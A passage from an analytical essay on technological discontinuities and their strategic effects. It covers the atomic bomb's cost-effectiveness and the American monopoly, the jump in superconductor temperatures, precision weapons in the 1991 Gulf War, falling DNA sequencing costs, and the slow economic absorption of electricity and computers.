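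Two other things made the change abrupt. First, most physicists came to believe nuclear weapons were possible only from about 1939, so there was no long period of slow work on a bomb that people already knew was possible. Second, the United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. The project cost around $2 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of a year's national output, and about 90 per cent of that went on factories and producing fissile material.

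Grace argues that the spending explains when the bomb arrived much better than it explains the size of the jump. If people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it each year, they would still have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones. She suggests that the project cost so much partly because there was no cheap, weak version to buy, and partly because a country at war would pay extra for speed. For example, enriching uranium by several methods in parallel took about half the budget, and other countries later built bombs for much less. She offers this as a guess and concedes that it leaves a coincidence, since fission was discovered just before the largest war in history for no known reason.

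### What a bomb's worth of damage cost

AI Impacts' finding that the bomb brought no clear progress in cost-effectiveness rests on these prices, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

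The pilot of the Nagasaki raid gave the price of an extra atomic bomb, $25 million at the time, to an admiral who asked him just before take-off. The prices of the conventional explosives come from a congressional hearing on military spending and cover only the material, not the casings and fuses. Even so, the bomb would have to have been far cheaper than these figures imply to be a bargain in 1945. It became one later, once the factories existed and designers had learned to get more energy from the same material.

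*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) suggests a general reason why the metrics that matter most tend to improve smoothly. People look hard for ways to improve them, and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find. Grace adds that the atomic bomb may be an exception, because it let one aircraft do the work of many, and aircraft and their crews cost much more than the bombs they drop.

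*How the Atomic Bomb Works*, a chapter of a 1946 report by American investigators who went to Japan after the war, estimates that 210 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs would have caused the same damage and casualties as the Hiroshima bomb, and 120 B-29s the same as the Nagasaki one. So a bomb with the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT caused as much damage as about a tenth of that weight of conventional bombs. Much of its energy went into the area near the centre, which a smaller blast would also have destroyed.

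This comparison makes the bomb look worse on cost. At the price of TNT, 2,100 tons of explosive would have cost about $22 million in 2014 dollars, against about $335 million for the atomic bomb. The bomb did reduce aircraft losses, but only modestly in August 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey records that B-29s flew 1,595 sorties against four Japanese cities over ten days in March and lost 22 aircraft. At that rate, a conventional raid by 210 B-29s would have lost about three. Against a country with working air defences, the bomb would have saved many more aircraft.

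On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 B-29s dropped incendiary bombs that burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed about 84,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed 4.7 square miles and killed 70,000 to 80,000. The United States could already destroy a city overnight, and the atomic bomb let it do so with one aircraft.

### A warmer superconductor

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists discovered the first, mercury, which superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature then rose slowly, by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Most physicists thought the standard theory, published in 1957, ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

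In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. The material was a surprise, but the temperature was only a modest advance. The following year a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached more than 90 kelvin, which AI Impacts puts 140 years ahead of trend. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

The new ceramics also passed what looked like a useful threshold, the 77 kelvin at which liquid nitrogen boils. Liquid nitrogen is much cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors needed. But superconductors are mostly useful as wire, and the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into long lengths that carry a large current. Manufacturers took decades to produce good wire from them, and most MRI scanners still use an older metal alloy.

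Both this jump and the atomic bomb followed an advance in basic physics, but such advances seldom produce a practical jump. Grace looked through a list of major discoveries and counted roughly seventy of similar importance in the twentieth century, few of which immediately gave people a new ability.

### Four years of American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use the monopoly to dominate its main rival, and in the early years it could not have done so.

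The most basic reason was that the United States had very few bombs. The official figures, published long afterwards in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, are lower than the estimates historians had been using. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a set of the older estimates, and *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, posted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP, includes estimates for the Soviet Union.

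| Year | American bombs, official | Total yield, megatons | American bombs, older estimate | Soviet bombs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 | 5 |

In September 1945 the air force secretly asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, according to the historical blog Restricted Data. The United States had material for one or two. It did not have 123 bombs until 1949, the year it lost its nuclear monopoly, or 466 until 1952. In a 1949 speech, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a handful of officials could say whether there were five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

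The survey of Japan gives a rough idea of what these numbers meant. If each bomb did as much damage as 2,100 tons of conventional bombs, the 50 bombs of 1948 equalled about 105,000 tons. American bombers dropped 104,000 tons on 66 Japanese cities in 1945 and destroyed about 40 per cent of the built-up area, but the Japanese government was still fighting in early August. Allied aircraft dropped more than ten times as much inside Germany, which fought on until armies occupied it. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of atomic bombs, since an air force could deliver 50 of them in days and the shock would have been far worse. But the Soviet Union was far larger than Japan, which had already lost its navy and most of its shipping.

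The bombs were also hard to deliver. In 1948 only about thirty B-29s could carry them, and these needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas to reach most Soviet cities. Assembling a bomb took a trained team about two days. In January 1949, when the new head of Strategic Air Command ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

In spring 1949, a committee of American army, navy and air force officers evaluated the current war plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The plan called for attacks on 70 Soviet target areas, mainly with atomic bombs. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that all the bombs would get through, and estimated as many as 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. The officers did not expect surrender, because they thought most Soviet citizens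 would take the bombing as proof that their government had been right about the West, and would fight harder. They also thought the attack would not seriously slow a Soviet advance into western Europe and the Middle East.

American planners feared that advance. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million to 1.5 million in two years, while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army in eastern and central Europe. Western estimates of Soviet strength were probably too high, since many divisions existed largely on paper, but they shaped what American leaders thought they could risk. Even so, Harmon's committee concluded that using the bomb early in a war would bring great advantages, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. The officers thought it would help win a war but did not think it could win one alone.

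Espionage shortened the American monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. It probably could not have saved much more, because the hard part was producing the plutonium. The most valuable secret was that a bomb would work, and the bombing of Hiroshima made that public.

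Political restraint is harder to separate from the shortage of bombs, since the shortage was partly a choice. In August 1945 the Manhattan Project's officers expected to produce about three bombs a month that autumn. A year later the United States had nine in total. Scientists had gone home, the reactors that made plutonium were having trouble, and the government had not treated bombs as urgent. In June 1946 the government proposed to put all atomic resources, including its own weapons, under an international authority. The plan failed because the Soviet Union objected to inspection. Congress then gave control of the weapons programme to civilians. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, President Truman refused to hand the bombs over to the military, and the B-29s he sent to Britain as a warning could not carry atomic bombs.

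The American nuclear monopoly may still have had some influence on Stalin. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and lifted the Berlin blockade in 1949, and some people credit the bomb for both. The Berlin airlift is a more direct explanation for the end of the blockade, however, and during the monopoly Stalin also tightened his hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and began the blockade itself.

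Bostrom's readers, discussing decisive strategic advantage, wondered whether the United States could have struck Soviet cities and rebuilt its stock of bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. It clearly could not have done so with the two bombs of 1945 or the nine of 1946. A government determined to try might have had about a hundred by 1947 if it had kept the wartime laboratories and factories working at full speed. Whether that would have been enough is uncertain, but the attack would have required a president willing to kill millions of people in a country that had just been an ally.

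## The 1990s and 2000s: precision weapons and DNA sequencing

In January 1991 the United States led a coalition against the Iraqi army occupying Kuwait, again with weapons that its opponent could not match. Unlike the atomic monopoly of the 1940s, this lead decided a war, and the Coalition's losses were so low that many officers and scholars concluded that warfare had changed for good. The largest jump in production in these decades was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell much faster than the price of aluminium had.

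### The weapons of 1991

American engineers developed most of the new weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, to make up for the larger Soviet army in Europe. Stealth aircraft reflected so little radar that they could bomb Baghdad on the first night. Laser-guided bombs steered towards a laser spot that an aircraft held on the target. Satellite navigation helped tank units find their way across the desert, and thermal sights let their gunners see enemy vehicles by their heat in darkness or blowing sand.

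Hardly any of this was new in 1991. American aircraft had wrecked North Vietnamese bridges with laser-guided bombs in 1972, and the first stealth squadron had been ready since 1983. Only about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft released in the war were guided. Portable satellite receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use, according to Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026). The 1991 war was the first in which one side used all these technologies together against a large army.

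The air campaign began on 17 January and the ground attack on 24 February. The ground campaign lasted four days, according to Jamieson's *The Victor* (2015), an American air force history. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle counts 240 dead among 795,000 Coalition troops, fewer than one in 3,000. *American Heritage* reports 147 Americans killed in action and 467 wounded. Estimates of Iraqi military deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. Equipment losses are clearer. The main American armoured force, VII Corps, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

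Israel's loss rate in its very one-sided victory of 1967 was more than ten times the Coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. The best published prewar forecast of Coalition casualties was three times too high, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

### The revolution in military affairs

Many people took the result as evidence of a "revolution in military affairs". They expected precise strikes from aircraft and missiles to decide future wars, the side that knew more about the battlefield to win, and armoured breakthroughs to become obsolete. The phrase was current in the armed forces by the time Admiral William Owens published "The American Revolution in Military Affairs" in the American military journal JFQ (1995).

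Some supporters wanted the United States to stop spending on tanks, aircraft carriers and non-stealth aircraft, and to protect the budget for new weapons even if training suffered. Air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo later in the decade strengthened their case. According to Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, many people took these campaigns to show that the United States could get what it wanted largely through air power, although substantial local armies were also fighting on the ground.

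If they were right, the new weapons were a very clear case of lumpy advantage, since any country that bought them and reorganised its forces around them would gain a great deal of power at once.

### Biddle's explanation

Biddle thought the technology mattered a great deal, but only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes and the attackers were skilled enough to exploit them.

He first argued that the simpler explanations were not enough. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing. Conscripts near the border gave up quickly, but divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, and of the regular army fought back with at least 600 tanks in total. Better tanks cannot be the whole explanation either. US Marines attacked in tanks of 1960s design, without thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. At the army's training centre in California,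 a practice enemy with simulated Soviet tanks almost always beat US units that had the newest American tanks.

Biddle argues that poor Iraqi skill alone cannot explain the coalition's low losses in 1991, because other armies had been as badly outclassed and still inflicted heavier losses. This is the weakest step in his argument because skill is hard to measure, as he admits, and the Iraqi army may have been further behind its opponents than he allows.

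His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February, when an American cavalry regiment came upon a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. Captain H.R. McMaster's troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter vehicles, destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and the Americans lost two, one to Iraqi fire and the other probably to friendly fire.

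The Iraqis had made two basic errors. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps stood out on the flat plain, and American shells went through both the sand and the tank behind it. Their forward posts also failed to warn the main force of the attack. Weeks of bombing had made the lack of warning worse, because crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, the usual targets of air attack. When the first shells landed, many crews thought it was another air raid and took cover while the Americans shot at their empty tanks.

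### Fighting the battle again

Analysts had an unusually detailed record of the battle, so they could rebuild it on a computer, vehicle by vehicle, and then change one thing at a time. Biddle reported eight versions of the simulation. The regiment had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning | About 2 |
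| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights, Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

If the effects of the two errors added up, correcting both would have raised American losses by about three vehicles. In the simulation, it raised them by nearly fifty. Either error alone let the Americans destroy the brigade with few losses, so the Iraqis gained almost nothing until they corrected both.

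Digging in hides a tank from thermal sights. The crew drives up to fire only when it spots an attacker, which in a sandstorm happens at short range, so the Americans lose their advantage in seeing further. A warning gets the crews back into their vehicles, which cancels the indirect effect of the bombing.

The figure of almost 50 is for something close to American crews in Iraqi tanks, not for a somewhat better Iraqi army. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) explains that the program gave every soldier American standards of skill unless the analysts added an error. An army with dozens of faults would have had to correct nearly all of them to do so well. The simulations also replay a single battle, on flat ground and in a sandstorm, where thermal sights mattered more than they would have in hills or on a clear day.

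Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. He therefore thought it a mistake to pay for new weapons by cutting training.

### The critics

The journal *International Security* published three replies in 1997, and Biddle answered all of them. The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough to produce the outcome. As evidence that skill could win without the best equipment, he cited Burqan, in Kuwait, where lightly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks fired at American ones from very close range and still lost badly, which he took to show that the American tank could win whatever the skill of its opponents.

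Biddle objected that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, while most Coalition troops had to attack prepared positions, which is harder. At Wadi al-Batin the Iraqis showed no sign of skill. At least 76 of their best tanks scored only four to eleven hits in total at point-blank range. Those few hits still knocked out four American tanks, so the American armour was far from invulnerable.

Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory, and he is probably right that the Coalition would have won just as lopsidedly with older weapons, as Israel did in 1967. Biddle wanted to explain a loss rate of one in 3,000, and the interaction he describes is the better explanation for that.

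In the second reply, Thomas Keaney defended the importance of air power. In the third, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited "situation awareness", roughly how well each side understood what was happening around it. Awareness is hard to separate from Biddle's factors, since it improves both with good sensors and with guard posts that reliably report what they see.

### Baghdad in three weeks

The second war against Iraq began on 20 March 2003, and American troops controlled the centre of Baghdad by 9 April. About two-thirds of the munitions that Coalition aircraft dropped were now guided, and the invading force was much smaller than that of 1991. Some 170 American and British troops had died by 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. The fighting between the armies was at least as one-sided as in the first war. This also fits Biddle's account fairly well,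 because the Iraqi army had become weaker and no more skilful between the wars.

Holding the country was much harder. Over the next eight years, insurgents killed most of the nearly 4,500 American service members who died in Iraq, often with home-made roadside bombs. At least tens of thousands of Iraqi civilians died. The insurgents lived among civilians and seldom gathered in groups large enough for aircraft to find and bomb. They avoided the exposure that had ruined the Republican Guard, using very simple equipment. Lin regards the insurgency as evidence that superior technology can win battles without achieving political aims.

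Other countries had meanwhile studied the American victories. Lin describes how China adopted many of the same technologies, particularly to keep American aircraft carriers away from its coast. Iran and North Korea invested in missiles and electronic warfare. In 2015 Russia fired long-range cruise missiles with conventional warheads at targets in Syria, nearly 25 years after American ships first fired similar missiles at Iraq.

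Simpler precision weapons reached armed groups sooner, though the most complex ones remain hard to copy. In 2006 the Lebanese militia Hezbollah used guided missiles to destroy Israeli tanks and hit an Israeli warship. The Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones in late 2023. In Ukraine both sides use cheap drones to find targets for artillery, so an army no longer needs a large air force to strike accurately. The American lead in long-range precision weapons lasted perhaps two decades, far longer than the atomic monopoly, but in that time the United States mostly fought insurgents and failed to defeat them.

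### Why militaries overrate new weapons

Lin thinks the American armed forces regularly overestimate what a new technology will do in its first years. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems of a missile defence system. The system's only site opened in 1975 and closed within months. The navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun, then cancelled it in 2021 because its barrels wore out quickly and it needed enormous power. Ukraine has intercepted many of the hypersonic missiles Russia has fired at it, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

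Some of the reasons apply to all large projects. Planners look at the best case and ignore how long similar projects took, and a manager whose programme is competing for money has little reason to dwell on its faults. Other reasons are more specific to the military. Officers learn never to accept defeat, which is more useful in battle than in judging a prototype. Lin also suspects that Americans drew too strong a lesson from the Second World War, in which radar and the atomic bomb seemed to have brought victory.

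Another error is to assume that rivals will not respond to a new weapon. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, and American officials expected to stay ahead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same, with larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and both countries became more vulnerable to a first strike.

Satellite navigation, by contrast, was underestimated. In 1977 government auditors criticised the programme because its future users had not established that they needed it. Today it guides nearly every American vehicle, aircraft and missile, and the armed forces worry about depending on it too much. Lin thinks people tend to overestimate a technology at first and underestimate it later. He mostly illustrates this with programmes that disappointed and doesn't count how many met their promises, so his examples explain why people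 are too optimistic better than they show how often.

### Reading DNA in parallel

A human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. No machine could read it in one go, so laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, read those and used computers to fit the results together.

Until 2007 most large laboratories used a method that the British chemist Frederick Sanger had invented thirty years earlier. A typical machine sorted copies of DNA fragments in 96 thin tubes, reading 96 fragments of 500 to 600 bases at a time. The newer machines fixed millions of fragments to a glass surface. They added one fluorescent base to every fragment, photographed the whole surface to see which base each had taken up, and repeated the cycle. Each cycle read one more base of millions of fragments, which spread the cost of chemicals and machine time over far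 more DNA.

Each read was much shorter, at 75 to 150 bases, and short reads are hard to fit together. But by then a computer could match each one against the reference sequence produced by the Human Genome Project, an international effort that ended in 2003. The first genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The reference was an overhang for the new machines, whose output would have been much less useful without it.

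### Sizing the break

Since 2001, NHGRI has collected sequencing costs from the laboratories it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full series. The cost per genome fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, then to $342,502 a year later and $7,743 in October 2011. By May 2022 it was $562.

The cost of DNA sequencing was already falling by about 35 per cent a year before the new machines, slightly faster than Moore's law, under which computing costs halve roughly every two years. The table below assumes a constant percentage fall, because a straight-line fall would have taken the cost to zero within six months.

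| From October 2007 to | Fall in cost | Years of earlier progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 2.3 times | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| October 2008 | 21 times | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| October 2011 | 923 times | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| May 2022 | 12,700 times | 22.2 | 7.6 |

If the break is treated as a single four-year jump, it is a discontinuity of about 12 years, just enough to count as substantial. If each record is measured separately, with the trend updated each time, every step is a discontinuity of less than two years. AI Impacts has not finished its own investigation, but it provisionally concludes that there was at least a moderate discontinuity. The thousandfold fall in cost is a smaller discontinuity than the *Great Eastern* on this scale because sequencing was already improving so quickly.

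The size of the lead also depends on the metric. The figures above are estimates for a good-quality genome, for which NHGRI assumes that short reads have to cover each base 30 times on average, against 6 times for the old ones. The cost per million bases of raw sequence was about 16 years ahead by October 2011, but a laboratory that wanted a whole genome could not use the extra lead, because it had to sequence more bases.

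NHGRI's accounting also made the break look sharper than it was. The new machines had been on sale for two or three years when NHGRI switched the series to them in January 2008. Laboratories had spent that time testing the machines, but the series counted only routine production and so left out the cost of testing.

The advance also did not surprise its funders. In 2004, when a good draft genome took 100 machines three or four months and cost about $10 million, NHGRI began a programme to cut the cost to $100,000 within five years. At the old rate of decline, it would have been about $1.2 million by then. The actual cost fell below $100,000 between July and October 2009, almost exactly on time.

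### How soon medicine changed

Before 2009, most of the DNA that NHGRI's laboratories sequenced came from species other than humans, including the chicken and the honeybee. From that year most of it was human, because scientists could now afford to compare many people. Illumina soon took most of the market for sequencing machines, but any laboratory with the money could buy one, so no country got far ahead.

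Doctors took longer to adopt sequencing. In 2008 NHGRI was funding work towards a $1,000 genome, partly for routine healthcare, and in 2010 it hoped to reach that price in three to five years. Its recorded cost per genome first fell below $1,000 in November 2019. Some medical uses did not need a whole genome. In 2011 companies in the United States began selling a blood test that detects Down's syndrome in a fetus by sequencing fragments of its DNA in the mother's blood, and tumour sequencing became common later in the decade. England's health service started a national genomic service in 2018. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus within weeks of the first reported cases, and vaccine makers used it to start their work.

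Most patients still receive treatment without having their genomes sequenced. The curve for sequencing costs excludes the cost of interpreting the results, which requires trained people and good records of which variants cause disease. For many common illnesses, knowing the sequence does not yet change what a doctor would prescribe.

### Tall buildings and slow light

The other jumps that AI Impacts found in these two decades were mostly modest and had little effect on anyone's power or income. The skyscraper Taipei 101 was 13 years ahead of the trend in building height in 2004. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which reached its full height in 2009, was about 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings but about 30 years ahead for all free-standing structures, because television towers had been taller than buildings for decades. The British jet car Thrust SSC broke the land speed record twice in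 1997. The two records were 25 and 13 years ahead of trend if the record's history is divided into several straight trends, but neither was a jump if it is treated as a single trend.

Physicists also learned to slow light down. The group index measures how many times slower a pulse of light travels in a material than in empty space. AI Impacts puts one method 22 years ahead of trend in 1995 and another 37 years ahead in 1999, when researchers in the United States slowed light to 17 metres a second in a very cold gas. Nobody has yet found a large practical use for slow light.

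None of the ten events that AI Impacts considers both large and robust dates from the 1990s or 2000s. Six came after 1900, five of them by 1957 and the last, a new superconductor, in 1987. Chess programs, particle accelerators and optical fibres all improved greatly in the 1990s and 2000s, but none made a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at its previous rate. However, the AI Impacts survey had no metric for the accuracy of bombs, and it did not try to measure the rise in productivity that computers brought to the American economy in the late 1990s.

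## Why most technologies take decades to be absorbed

Computers were a large part of the reason American productivity rose in the late 1990s, but the first microprocessor had gone on sale in 1971. Electricity took even longer. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories got most of the benefit in the 1920s. Both are general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy, and the economic historian Paul David thought the delay with electricity helped to explain the delay with computers.

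### Motors on old shafts

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Motors took another two decades to supply half of that power.

The reason lies in how a steam-powered factory worked, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs from the engineering press of the time. One engine turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however many machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or an entire factory.

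The first electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the steam engine. In some textile mills a single large motor turned the shafts for more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that they could stop one group while the rest kept running. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving cut total costs by at most about 0.75 per cent.

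The large gain came from putting a separate motor on every machine. This needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But it removed the shafts, so manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machines and workers. Most of the people who made such reports at engineering meetings were enthusiasts, so the figures are probably high. Still, the advantage was public knowledge in 1901, and most factories took another twenty years or more to act on it.

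| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because manufacturers were adding motors to plants that still had their old equipment.

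### Why the gain came in the 1920s

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay in electrifying factories mainly to old plants that still worked. A factory built around shafts might have decades of use left, and scrapping it to save on handling costs seldom paid. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when its price fell substantially in real terms. By then utilities had built larger stations, linked them into regional networks and largely escaped regulation by town governments.

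After the First World War, firms had money to invest and built new plants. In manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, or 76 per cent over the decade. Growth sped up in thirteen of fourteen major industry groups.

So a technology that was slow to be absorbed produced a fairly sudden gain. At the old trend of 1 per cent a year, the 76 per cent gain would have taken 57 years, so by 1929 American manufacturing was 47 years ahead of that trend. If each year's gain counts as a separate step, as it would for a record broken every year, no step is more than about five years ahead of the trend.

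Electrification was only part of the explanation. David found that the growth of motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth. David and Wright add that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher in real terms after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise, and workers who stayed longer in their jobs were better suited to plants that a single mistake could disrupt. Without the rise in wages, the electric factory might have spread even more slowly.

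In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) built a mathematical model to see which parts of the historians' explanation could produce such a long delay. In their model, a manufacturer can adopt a new technology only by closing a plant and opening another, and then needs years to learn how to run it. The model produces a long delay only if the technology is built into the plant and manufacturers have more expertise to lose in a slow-moving old economy than in a fast-moving new one. If either assumption is dropped, the transition is almost immediate. Under these assumptions, someone who is very good at running a steam factory can sensibly refuse a new system that is at first only slightly better. This does not prove that American manufacturers behaved this way, but it shows that the delay can be explained without ignorance or stubbornness.

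### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied three years later that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos. Edison's station was eighteen years old in 1900, and the microprocessor was nineteen years old when David wrote.

The reply held up fairly well. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3 per cent a year until about 2004. Some of the increase came from the computer industry itself, which was making far better machines for the same money. The rest came largely from firms that used computers to reorganise, such as retailers that tracked stock from the warehouse to the till. Growth then fell back to roughly its old rate. By 2004 American workers were producing about 13 per cent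 more per hour than they would have on the earlier trend, a large gain for a whole economy but much less dramatic than the gain in the factories of the 1920s.

David also saw a reason why computers should be absorbed more slowly than electricity. A steam engine wears out, and its owner then has to decide what to replace it with. A firm's records and procedures don't wear out in that way, so the decision may never come up. But the gain from computers arrived about 25 years after the microprocessor, compared with about 40 years for electricity, though the wait is longer if counted from the business computers of the 1950s.

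### The average lag between countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The delay varied widely between countries and between technologies. They attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries to differences in adoption.

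Later studies found similar averages. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018) found 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* found 41 years for 31 technologies. The three studies share methods and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies.

Comin and Mestieri distinguish two things in a country's record of use: how late a technology arrives and how intensively people use it once it is there. The gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries has narrowed, while the gap in intensity has widened. Fink and colleagues put use in developing economies at 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones, though this gap has begun to close for technologies invented since 2000.

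Newer technologies arrive sooner. According to Fink and colleagues, the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. These figures may overstate the fall, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years, and countries still waiting for it may drop out of the average. But *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found a similar trend using a different measure. Countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4 per cent a year, which halves a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

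These lags don't include the delay in American factories. The United States counts as having adopted electric power in the 1880s, so its lag in these data is close to zero, and the forty years its factories spent rebuilding came after that. An average over 166 countries is also a poor guide to rivals at the frontier, who usually get a technology within a few years of each other, as Europe and the United States did with cheap aluminium.

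### Poor first versions

A new technology often works badly when it first appears, which gives people another reason to wait. Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed this while working on its survey of discontinuities, and he lists examples in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022). The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient. The first laser produced a spot too dim to photograph for publication.

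His explanation is that inventors give up everything else to reach the one goal that counts. Builders of an aircraft that has to cross an ocean, for example, sacrifice payload and comfort for range. This leaves many easy improvements for later, so progress often speeds up. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the first laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years, a billionfold gain.

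A lead is also worth more when progress is faster. If the brightness of lamps doubles every ten years, someone two years ahead has a lamp about 15 per cent brighter than a rival's, but if it doubles every six months, the same lead gives a lamp sixteen times as bright. The inventor of a poor first version may gain almost nothing, while whoever is ahead a few years later, when the technology is improving fastest, could gain a great deal.

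The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. He thinks that engineers with more time, less secrecy and plenty of material would probably have built a useless test device first. Material would have been scarce in peacetime too, so it is not clear that anyone would have used it on such a device, but his general point holds. Lasers were cheap to build and rebuild, so the first one did not need to be good.

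Korzekwa acknowledges that he tested these patterns loosely. His examples came mostly from candidates for discontinuities, and he estimates about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of his claims is mostly wrong. Computer hardware is a counterexample to the speeding-up, since it kept improving at much the same rate even as the underlying technology changed. Which version counts as the first is also partly a matter of choice. A history of steam power could begin with Thomas Newcomen's pump of 1712, which was useful at coal mines, or with earlier devices that were barely useful.

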